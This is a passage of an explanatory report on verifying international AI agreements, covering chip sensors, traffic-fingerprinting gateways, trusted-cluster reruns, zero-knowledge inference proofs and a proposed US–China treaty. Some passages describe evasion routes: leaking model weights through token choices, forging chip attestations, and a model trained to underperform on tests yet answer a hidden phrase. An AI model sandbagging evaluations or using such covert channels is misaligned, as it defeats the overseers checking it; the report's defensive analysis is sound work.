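The true figure could be much lower or higher, because the estimate rests on a single alarm. If false alarms come at random, one in 8.8 hours is consistent with anything from one a fortnight to one every 95 minutes. For 10,000 chips, that is about 30 to 6,300 false alarms an hour. The figure is even less certain for busy chips, because the alarm came while the chip was idle and less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours was declared inference. Seeing no alarms in so short a time rules out only rates above about six an hour for each chip.

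Sharing sensors could reduce the number of false alarms. With one sensor for each server of eight chips, 10,000 chips would need 1,250 sensors, which would produce about 140 false alarms an hour if each performed like Kimpson's. But training on one of the eight chips would make up only part of the sensor's signal, and Kimpson did not test a shared sensor.

A more promising way is to keep the separate sensors and count how many chips are in alarm at once. Kimpson's one false alarm lasted no more than about 15 seconds. If each chip had one false alarm of that length every 8.8 hours, about five chips in 10,000 would be in false alarm at any moment. A training run of 10^24 operations spread over 90 days would need about 320 chips, on the earlier assumptions about chip speed. A verifier who investigated only when more than 30 chips were in alarm would hardly ever investigate because of chance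 false alarms and would still notice such a run. The weak point is that this assumes false alarms are independent. If the operator installed new inference software missing from the baseline, thousands of chips might go into alarm together.

The verifier could also follow up each alarm automatically by rerunning the declared computation for the suspicious minute and checking whether it gives the declared result. At 1,100 alarms an hour, these reruns would keep about 19 chips busy, or 0.2 per cent of the total. If the reruns cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms, inspectors would still have 11 an hour to deal with, or about one an hour if they cleared 99.9 per cent.

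### Fingerprinting the traffic

Following up an alarm in this way requires a reliable record of what the chips received and produced. The Secure Gateway Device, the fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues proposed in June 2026, would create that record without showing it to the verifier. It would sit on every data cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world.

The device copies all the data passing in either direction and computes hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, and both sides record when each one arrives. The operator stores the data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks the operator for the data behind them, together with the declared jobs that produced it. The operator cannot make up data to match an old hash, because finding any would take an impossible amount of computing. If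 the declared jobs account for the traffic and would have kept the chips busy during that time, the operator had little capacity left for anything else.

The number of random challenges the verifier needs does not depend on the size of the data centre. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. The device sends its hashes through an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that divides a beam of light, so that both sides get the same signal. The operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving, and the verifier can confirm that the operator has not altered them. The device also overwrites unused fields in each data packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the timing. When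 a field needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

Hashes can still reveal secrets if each one covers too little data. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and typically chooses from about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could compute all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and look up each token of the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or computing each hash over a larger group of packets.

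Storage would be affordable. On deliberately wasteful assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to keep about 1.3 million terabytes of output a year. The hard drives would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

A more basic limitation is that the device monitors only the boundary. An operator could still train a forbidden model inside, though the design aims to stop the results from leaving unnoticed. That works only if the results have no other way out, so guards and sensors would have to ensure that nobody carried a drive out or installed a hidden transmitter. Taps on the cables between the chips would give more direct evidence of training, but those cables carry far more data. Taps are also no help with a data centre that the state never declared.

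### Rerunning a sample in a trusted cluster

Once the operator has produced the data behind a hash, someone has to check that the declared job gives that output. The data may include customers' conversations and the model's weights, so the check must happen in a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have vetted and isolated from other networks.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how this could work in a room inside the operator's data centre. The verifier sends in the chosen hashes over a one-way link, and the operator supplies the matching data, along with the model and the settings for the job. The verifier and the operator each have a small, simple computer in the room, which checks the data against the hashes and then sends the inputs to a set of fast AI chips that repeat the job. These chips never receive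 the declared output, so a chip that had been tampered with could not copy it. Each computer compares the new result with the declared one, and a verdict leaves the room only if the two computers agree. If nothing is wrong, the verifier learns only that the hashes passed.

The draft treats different kinds of failed check differently. If the operator cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the declaration may be false or there may be a technical fault. If the two computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and the disagreement needs explaining. A dishonest verifier could still leak a secret by programming its computer to fail on purpose, signaling one bit each time, so the draft proposes an agreed limit on faults.

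Investigating mismatches could become a serious political problem. If states could always blame a mismatch on a faulty chip, the checks would deter nobody, but if every mismatch counted as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. The draft calls for tests to establish how often honest systems produce mismatches. It also calls for an agreed series of investigative steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a finding of error or cheating. It leaves defining those steps to later work.

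### Why honest reruns differ

Identical jobs can give slightly different results because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts and add the parts in an order that can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests they are processing together.

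Usually the difference is too small to matter. But when a language model rates two possible next tokens as almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer may then be very different. A verifier who compared only the final texts would often accuse honest operators.

The verifier can avoid this by feeding the declared answer back through the model one token at a time and checking whether each token was a plausible choice at that point. This check needs a tolerance, which the two sides can set by running known honest jobs many times, measuring how much the results vary, and choosing a cut-off that wrongly rejects an acceptable share. If that share is one in 10,000, a million checks a day would produce about 100 mismatches from honest work. The verifier would therefore look at the daily total. A total of 110 would be unremarkable, but an operator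 who falsified one job in 10,000 would raise it to about 200.

A looser tolerance causes fewer false accusations but gives a cheat more freedom. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token by choosing among tokens that all pass the check. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest gap left in their design.

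The best remedy is to eliminate the variation. Many systems already give bit-for-bit identical results when the chips, software and grouping of requests are the same. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software designed to give identical results however the requests are grouped, reportedly with little loss of speed. The operator would have to record the settings of every job, and the trusted cluster would need the same kind of chip or an exact simulation of it. The tolerance could then be close to zero, and almost any mismatch would need an explanation.

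### A neutral data centre

The verifier would find it easier to believe the results if the trusted cluster were outside the operator's building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) proposed a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard together. Neither side would have access to the data inside.

Their scheme begins in the operator's own data centres, where equipment that both sides have inspected makes cryptographic commitments to the data, code and models in use. Like the hashes above, a commitment reveals nothing by itself but lets the operator prove later that the data has not changed. When the verifier wants to check a job, the operator sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre, where computers confirm that it matches the commitment, run the agreed tests and release only the results.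 The verifier can keep some tests secret so that the operator cannot prepare for them.

The commitments could come from security features in the AI chips or from separate equipment on the network. Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install the separate equipment in as little as several months of focused work, because it does a simple job and does not need the most advanced chips. New security features in chips would take several years, since manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. But Harack and colleagues also acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of using the network equipment on a large scale.

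They estimate that, with the whole scheme, states could verify rules on AI development in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. In their summary of different agreements, they rate such rules as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious work. They make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that even military and intelligence uses will need checking. The estimate is an expert judgement that depends on political will, so it is a weak guide to the actual date. The preparation would take much longer than the 90-day training run in the earlier illustration.

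The two designs differ over whether rivals can ever trust the same machines. Harack and colleagues want both sides to inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is more sceptical, noting that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Giving each side its own computer avoids this problem and seems safer for the comparison itself, but it would not settle where to put the building. A government that left the agreement could seize a data centre on its own territory, while a site in a third country would require the operator to send its most valuable data abroad.

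### Prototypes in late 2026

Most of this equipment exists only as separate parts. Stock exchanges already use similar devices to copy and timestamp trades, and engineers have built machines that remove hidden messages from network traffic at 100 billion bits a second. But when Cankaya and colleagues published their design, they had tested it only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second. They expected a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

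The trial system that Amodo described in the summer of 2026 combines network taps with reruns on Nvidia H200 chips, using a method called DiFR that allows for small differences between runs. The company is also working on fingerprinting, power analysis and ways to wipe a computer's memory, and it hosted the chip and sensors for Kimpson's experiment. Lucid Computing's test site uses racks of older H100 chips inside a research cluster. The government-funded team that attacks the checks there also has technical authority over the test plan, so Lucid cannot limit the tests to attacks it expects its checks to survive. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in seeing the field grow.

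Developers also have to decide which claims to verify first. Many favour inference-only verification, which means proving that a data centre is running permitted models and training nothing. Reruns suit this well, because each answer is a small job that a trusted cluster can repeat, and taps can surround groups of a few hundred chips. Training ties many more chips together, so the verifier would need a much larger boundary or taps that can handle the traffic between chips. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying almost entirely on the easier claim. Checking training is harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits. The rival in the opening example would need such checks, because its agreement allows training below a certain size.

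None of these tools was ready to deploy at the start of December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. An agreement to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. With working taps and reruns, the data centres could reopen for permitted work, which would make a pause much cheaper for the states that agreed to it.

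## Cryptographic proofs and chip security features: checking a model without seeing its weights

Reruns need a cluster of computers that two rival governments both accept. With a cryptographic proof, the operator could do the work on its own chips, and the verifier could check the result on an ordinary computer in its own country. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists such proofs as a "tentative plan B", in case they mature enough to replace the trusted cluster.

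Their most natural use is to enforce a rule about a particular model. Suppose an agreement lets companies serve only models that have passed an agreed test, for example on whether a model helps users make biological weapons. An operator could submit a cautious model for the test and then serve a different one. Users would not notice, because both would answer most questions in much the same way. An inspector could detect the swap by comparing the two models' weights, but the operator will not hand them over. The operator therefore has to show that the model in use is the one that passed, without revealing its weights.

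Companies have their own reasons to want these checks. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that they would help a developer detect an insider who had tampered with a deployed model. It also says that proving which version of a model is running would be commercially useful and is within reach of current methods.

### From a fingerprint to a proof

Before the test, the operator publishes a fingerprint of the weights. Like the commitments in the neutral data centre scheme, the fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, and no other weights will match it. The verifier then sends the test questions, and the operator returns each answer with a proof that the model behind the fingerprint produced it. Later, the verifier asks for proofs of replies to ordinary users. If those proofs match the fingerprint, the users are getting the model that the verifier tested.

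*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could prove a test score this way, but the system worked only for very small models. The largest had about 250,000 weights, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), while large models now have hundreds of billions.

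Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. For example, Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they are different colours. Ben puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and she would get 20 answers in a row right only about once in a million attempts (1 ÷ 2^20). After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

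Proving a model's answer means proving billions of multiplications and additions. Many proof systems write the calculation out as a long table and turn the table into polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 7. Two different polynomials of degree *d* (the highest power of *x*) can agree at no more than *d* points, so a single false line in the table changes the polynomial's value at almost every point. Checking one random point will almost certainly expose the error. With a degree of one million and 2^64 points to choose from, the check would miss it less than once in ten trillion tries. The software picks the points by hashing what the operator has already committed to, so the operator cannot choose convenient ones. It also mixes in random numbers to hide the weights.

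### Anthropic's prototype

Until recently, such proofs took far too long for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best of them as thousands of times slower than running the model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026), written with co-authors from MIT and other universities, reports a much faster system. It uses a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

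The researchers tested their prototype, FlashProve, on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights that anyone can download. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the main measurements. Computing the fingerprint took about 39 minutes, and one fingerprint covers roughly 16 million requests. A single Nvidia H100 chip then proved about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds without access to the weights. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, researchers had proved Maverick's output only once before, and they needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve was more than 5,000 times as fast per token.

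Proving still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. This comparison is slightly uneven because the proofs used a version of the model with 4-bit weights, while the ordinary runs used an 8-bit version (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The speed comes partly from the design of the model, Maverick, which is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token. FlashProve does work only for those weights.

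FlashProve limits each request to 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words. That is enough for a short question and answer, but many of the abilities that worry governments appear only when a model works through a long task, such as breaking into a computer network. FlashProve could not yet prove the results of a test that long.

The code also needs more checking. Anthropic's model Claude helped to build it, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. The operator's program, which produces the cryptographic proofs, has no formal checks. This matters most to the operator, because a bug in that program could leak information about the weights. It should not make a false statement pass, because the verifier's own program decides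 whether to accept a proof.

Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress" and has published the code, so sceptics can repeat the measurements. Another group, Attestable, announced in August that it had proved 53 tokens a second on one H100 with a smaller model. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the technology consultancy noze, points out that Attestable had released nothing that would let outsiders rerun its tests.

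### How many replies a budget could cover

If a proof costs *k* times as much as the reply, an operator that budgets a share *b* of its normal running cost for proofs can prove a share *b* ÷ *k* of its replies. The table applies Anthropic's range for *k*, 70 to 95, to a service that gives a million replies a day, all of similar length. The last column shows how long it would take to collect 300 proofs, enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who uses the wrong model for one reply in a hundred.

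| Extra computing for proofs | Share of replies proved | Proofs a day | Time to collect 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 7,000 to 9,500 | 105 to 143 | 2 to 3 days |
| 10% | 1 in 700 to 950 | 1,050 to 1,430 | 5 to 7 hours |
| 100% | 1 in 70 to 95 | 10,500 to 14,300 | 30 to 41 minutes |

Proving every reply would take 70 to 95 times the operator's present computing power, which no company would accept. Using 1 per cent of its present computing power for proofs would be enough to catch a swap that affected every reply almost at once. A rarer swap would be harder to catch. If the operator gave an untested model only to a few military customers, who received one in 10,000 replies, the verifier would need about 30,000 proofs. Collecting them would take seven to nine months at this service, but only two or three days at one with 100 million replies a day.

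The operator must not know in advance which replies the verifier will check, or it could use the approved model for those and another for the rest. FlashProve produces its proofs after the model has generated its reply, so the verifier could choose at random from the replies whose hashes a network tap had already recorded.

The agreed test is small enough to prove in full, since ten thousand questions at the maximum length would occupy one H100 for about 26 hours. But the operator's chips have to process the questions, so the operator would see the test and could prepare its next model for it. A trusted cluster could hide the questions from the operator as well as the weights from the verifier, which may make it worth building for secret tests.

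### Proofs about training

A proof of inference confirms which model wrote a reply, but not how much computing went into training it. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design for proving both, but they have not yet built the full system.

Before training, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the training procedure, the data and the model's initial weights. The auditor then picks some of the data at random, and the developer proves that it has carried out one training step on that data as described. This "genesis proof" links the published plan to actual computation on physical chips.

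During training, the chips hash their intermediate results at every step, and network taps hash the data that passes between servers. The auditor can challenge any step, and the developer then repeats it from stored weights and proves that randomly chosen entries in the result are correct and match the hashes. If 4,605 entries are checked, the chance of missing a deviation that affects at least 1 per cent of the result's entries is about one in 10^20. The same check would miss a deviation affecting one entry in 10,000 63 per cent of the time.

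The third type of proof would be the most useful for a limit on training. The developer commits in advance to a maximum number of operations, and the proofs include a running total. Once the total passes the maximum, the developer can't produce a valid proof, so the auditor could learn of a breach during the run. The developer could also commit to other claims, such as using no reinforcement learning or keeping certain material out of the training data.

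Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate of roughly 500,000 times the cost of training. The new design is so much cheaper because the chips do the training as usual and the proof covers only the sampled entries, not the whole calculation.

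Most of the overhead comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time. This part is estimated at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The estimate comes from a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips, but it is meant to represent Meta's training run for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 chips. The estimate also assumes one particular way of dividing the work among chips. With another common method, current settings for exact repetition would cut the speed of communication between chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

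The design also depends on the network taps, because without them a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place. The strongest version needs taps that the auditor owns and installs, so it still requires equipment in the operator's building. Even these taps would miss traffic between chips in the same server.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working demonstration is possible within about 36 months, by mid-2029. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that decides how to adjust each weight, for a model with at least a million weights. They say nobody has done this in zero knowledge, and that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. The first version would also leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. These make up much of what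 leading developers now do, so the date looks optimistic for a system that could police those developers.

If the design worked, it would complement proofs of inference. The operator could use the last fingerprint from a training run when serving the model, which would tie the deployed model to a run of known size. At present the fingerprints would not match, because developers usually improve a model with reinforcement learning before releasing it, and that changes the weights.

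### What chips can attest

Security features in AI chips offer another kind of evidence, and some chips already on sale have them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how they work in Nvidia's H100. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware (its built-in control software) with a valid signature. It can then produce an attestation, a signed report containing hashes of what it has loaded. The verifier compares these with hashes of the approved software and model.

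Anthropic has described a similar arrangement for protecting customers' data, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read it. Attestation avoids the heavy computation of a zero-knowledge proof, so an operator could attest every reply instead of a small sample.

Large models are harder to protect because they run on many chips. A model with two terabytes of weights needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the protection has to cover all of them and the links between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the H100 generation could not extend the protection across several chips, and that Nvidia planned to add support in its next generation. Newer chips may have partly solved this, but in May 2026 *AViD Workshop 2026* still described current systems as typically unsuitable for large-scale training, or for running models with several terabytes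 of weights.

A rival state also has to trust the chip's maker. Nvidia vouches that a key belongs to a genuine chip, and anyone who controlled Nvidia's signing keys could vouch for a fake one. American inspectors at a Chinese data centre with Nvidia chips might accept this risk, since Nvidia has little reason to help China cheat. Chinese inspectors at an American data centre would rely on a company that the American government can pressure, perhaps in secret. If China used its own chips, the Americans would have the same objection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the small number of suppliers a liability for any international agreement.

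Even an honest maker may not be able to protect a chip that sits in the operator's building for years. noze notes that the H100's guarantees do not extend to sophisticated physical attacks, which a government could afford. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older system for protecting software on ordinary processors. An operator that extracted the key from an AI chip could sign false reports about which software the chip had run.

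*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, as it does with the IAEA's seals. Sealed enclosures around the chips could reveal tampering in this way. States could also publish the design of the security circuits for both sides to examine, though they would still have to take apart a random sample of chips to confirm that the factory had followed it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that developing and installing special verification chips would take six to ten years.

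A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in the chip's maker. A rigged chip may fail to produce a valid proof, but it cannot produce one for a false statement unless the mathematics or the checking software is flawed. The operator could therefore combine the two methods by attesting every reply and proving a random sample. A mismatch in the sample would show that the attestations were unreliable.

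### Cheaper fingerprints of a model's activity

A verifier with access to the weights can use a method that takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it writes. Before choosing each token, a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations, and a different model would produce different ones. After every 32 tokens, TOPLOC records the 128 largest activations, which rounding errors affect least, and packs them into 258 bytes.

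To check a reply, the verifier passes the finished text through the same model and compares the activations, allowing for small differences. This is quicker than the original run because the model can read the whole text at once instead of writing it token by token. In tests on three fairly small models, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, even when the two runs used different types of chip. The record for a reply of 1,024 tokens would take about 8 kilobytes, less than a two-thousandth the size of a FlashProve proof.

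TOPLOC was designed for customers who rent computers to run models with public weights. For a secret model, the check would have to run in a trusted cluster, so TOPLOC could reduce the computation needed for reruns but could not replace them. The fingerprint also depends only on how the approved model processes a text, so an operator could write a reply with a different model, pass it once through the approved one and submit the resulting activations. To catch this, the verifier would also have to check that the approved model was likely to generate those words.

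*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to save effort, in which the operator commits to a record of the whole calculation and then opens only a few randomly chosen parts. This reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds on models including one with 7 billion weights. However, a few random checks can miss a small change, and each opened part may reveal something about the model.

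### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A fingerprint covers only the model's weights. Developers often also give a model hidden instructions and tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and these can make the same weights more or less dangerous. The verifier would need proof of the complete input, including any hidden instructions, and would have to test the model with the tools that users will get. Any change to the weights, even a harmless correction, produces a new fingerprint. Developers update their models often, so the parties would have to decide which changes require a full new test.

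The test itself may be poor. A proof can show that a model answered only 2 per cent of questions about weapons correctly, but not whether it could have answered the rest. A developer could train a model to give wrong answers to questions that look like a test and useful answers to a customer who knows a certain phrase. The weights would be the same in both cases, and every proof would be valid. Even if every number in the risk report came with a proof, METR would still have doubts about whether its methods would have revealed a higher risk at Anthropic.

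Proofs about a declared model also cannot rule out a second, undeclared model, whether it runs in a hidden data centre or a declared one, because a valid proof shows that a chip did certain work, not that it did nothing else. To rule out other work, the verifier would still need chip counts and compute accounts.

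## A US–China agreement to declare large training runs

Chip counts, reruns and proofs are useful to a rival only if an agreement gives somebody the right to demand them. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, has outlined such an agreement in enough detail to test. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed number of operations on "covered" chips, and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would give each government warning of the other's large runs but would not limit their size.

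National law in both countries would oblige AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The two governments would jointly run a secretariat that would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for managed access if the evidence pointed to a violation. Both sides would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley leaves out other countries to keep the case simple, but a real agreement would need their help, because they host chips that either side could use.

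### From a mismatch to a consequence

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and the United States has declared that a site with 40,000 chips serves customers. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed, the site can do about 1.4 × 10^24 operations a day. A secret training run that used the whole site would cross the threshold after about 72 days.

Two weeks into such a run, the secretariat notices that the power meters show busy chips while the network taps show very little text leaving the building. The run has reached 19 per cent of the threshold. The secretariat asks for an explanation within a week. There are several innocent possibilities. The operator may be running many small training jobs, each far below the threshold, or testing new software while customers use another site. It may also be doing classified work for an intelligence agency.

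The answer does not satisfy the secretariat, so it requests a visit, and inspectors arrive five days later. They check serial numbers and sensors, and choose stored records at random to rerun in a trusted cluster. The host covers equipment unrelated to the question. If the inspectors reach a finding by day 30, the run is about 41 per cent complete and there is still time to stop it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a slower timetable, which allows ten days for an explanation, about five before inspectors enter and up to 30 after the inspection for the final report. Under that timetable, the finding would come on about day 62, when the run would be at 86 per cent of the threshold. A site with twice as many chips would have crossed the threshold nearly four weeks before the finding. Daley argues that a system that finds a run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not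 a warning", and therefore wants evidence from the chips during training and a rapid challenge process.

Daley mentions enhanced inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access as examples of consequences. Enhanced inspection would suit an operator that stopped the run and declared it late. Suspending market access would fit better if the government refused the visit or let the run continue.

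Two problems could make this procedure fail. At 41 per cent, the operator has not carried out a run above the threshold, and it could say that it meant to stop at 90 per cent. The agreement would therefore need a lower trigger, such as a duty to report any run that passes half the threshold. The second problem is that a secretariat with two members cannot settle a dispute by majority vote. If both governments had to approve each visit, the accused government could block it, so a request would have to lead automatically to a visit, perhaps with a yearly quota like those in the missile treaties.

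### What a visit gives away

The classified explanation is the hardest to check. If the site really is analysing intercepted messages, the United States can clear itself of suspicion only by letting inspectors, including Chinese officials, near the machines doing that work.

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this kind of problem as the main obstacle to arms control. Rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome without paying for weapons, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. A deal is possible only if the least access that would reassure one side is no greater than the most the other can safely give. Otherwise both may keep arming even though both would prefer to stop.

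One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where the government's fear of inspectors was partly justified. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iran has made a similar complaint about inspectors and targeting since 2025.

The difficulty also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how the mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley draws on their work to compare technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are clearly military and separate from industry, while biotechnology is widely used in industry and its military uses are hard to distinguish. Daley puts AI clusters in between. The buildings are easy to spot,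 but the same chips may serve commercial customers and the armed forces on the same day. An inspector checking how those chips are used might learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

Some information leaks through the declarations themselves. If a state declares runs of 1, 3 and 9 × 10^26 operations at six-month intervals, its rival can see that the runs triple in size each time and can guess the size of the next one. Encryption cannot hide this, because the rival is supposed to read the declarations. The two sides could agree to declare only that a run exceeds the threshold, but then a run barely above it would look the same as one a hundred times larger.

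### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley's central claim is that in AI, solving one of these problems can worsen another. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden run is also better at extracting secrets from the same records. The inspected state must also consider what its rival might infer from stored data using more powerful AI a few years later, so it hands over less. This leaves the rival less certain, and it asks for more.

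Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival needs 60 records a month to be confident that there is no undeclared run, and the host can safely release 80. Any number from 60 to 80 would work. Better software then cuts the rival's need to 30. If it also cuts the safe number to 50, the range of workable numbers is as wide as before. If it cuts the safe number to 20, no number works. So better monitoring can destroy a deal, as Daley says, but only if it improves spying faster than it improves detection.

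Domestic politics can make matters worse. Daley draws on a history of nuclear verification by Nancy Gallagher, who found that politicians determine how much checking is adequate, whatever the instruments can detect. In the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but it required the right rock, a great deal of digging and no other telltale signs, and opponents tended to assume that a cheating country would manage all of this. Someone who dislikes an AI agreement could likewise present every imaginable way of splitting up a training run as proof that verification is hopeless.

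Meeting such demands can be very intrusive. If critics insist that a verifier catch one false record in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, it has to check about 30,000 records instead of 3,000. When analysts read the records, they see ten times as much sensitive material, which makes Daley's feedback loop plausible.

The loop is much weaker if no person reads the records. Computers in a trusted cluster can check 30,000 records and release only whether the records passed. An essay published by Lawfare, an American website on law and security, describes such "privacy-preserving" computation as a possible solution for a US–China treaty. With reruns and cryptographic proofs, a host can safely let the verifier check more without making the verifier less certain, which is the opposite of what Daley fears.

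Daley would accept some of this reply, but says it needs a property he calls "filterability". The verifier should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to confirm what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it a conjecture that anyone could do so for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Repeated answers can together reveal more than each does alone, and a verdict on one site reveals more when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and chip orders. A promise to delete old records is also hard to check, because the original disk looks the same whether or not someone secretly copied a file before deleting it.

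Daley's warning therefore applies most strongly to his own reference case, in which a jointly run office receives reports of chip use. Sending fewer reports and more pass-or-fail results would reduce the danger. The visit to the classified site would still be a problem because the equipment that produces those results would have to sit among the secret machines.

### Chinese views and the joint paper of November

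Chinese writers have their own reasons for distrusting declarations. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects that American institutions write most of the standards by which American companies call their models safe. Dong thinks that terms such as "frontier threshold" also protect chosen companies and end up "giving export controls a respectable name". But Dong concedes Washington's point that an open safety pledge "without external verification offers scant reassurance". Dong accepts the logic of the usual advice to build trust first and cooperate later, but thinks the order is wrong.

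Dong's alternative is close to the technical part of Daley's. Systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and cryptography would let outsiders check these records without seeing weights or data. Dong wants this verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", and expects it to be as adversarial as arms control, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test.

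Chinese officials have been less specific. In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" and devoted one of the speech's four main parts to safety, according to CISS, the Tsinghua security centre where Dong works. The phrase is as consistent with having no inspections as it is with Dong's proposals.

A longer joint proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), came out on 24 November. Twelve researchers from China, the United States and Europe wrote it. They draw on past cooperation to consider how far the two countries could go, then examine how to turn a broad goal into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, "this site trained no model above the threshold in March" is such a claim, but "China will develop AI responsibly" is not.

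Shih and colleagues divide the ways of checking a claim into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The tools described so far roughly fit these approaches, and would require different things from the two governments.

| Approach | Tools that fit it | What the inspected side gives up | What the checking side has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Audits, interviews, managed visits | Some privacy, since foreigners enter its sites and question its staff | Limits on what its inspectors may see |
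| Proof | Fingerprints of models, zero-knowledge proofs | Computing time, and the freedom to change a record later | A narrow answer to a narrow question |
| Infrastructure | Network taps, sensors, trusted clusters | Sole control of some equipment in its data centres | Machines that its rival has also examined |

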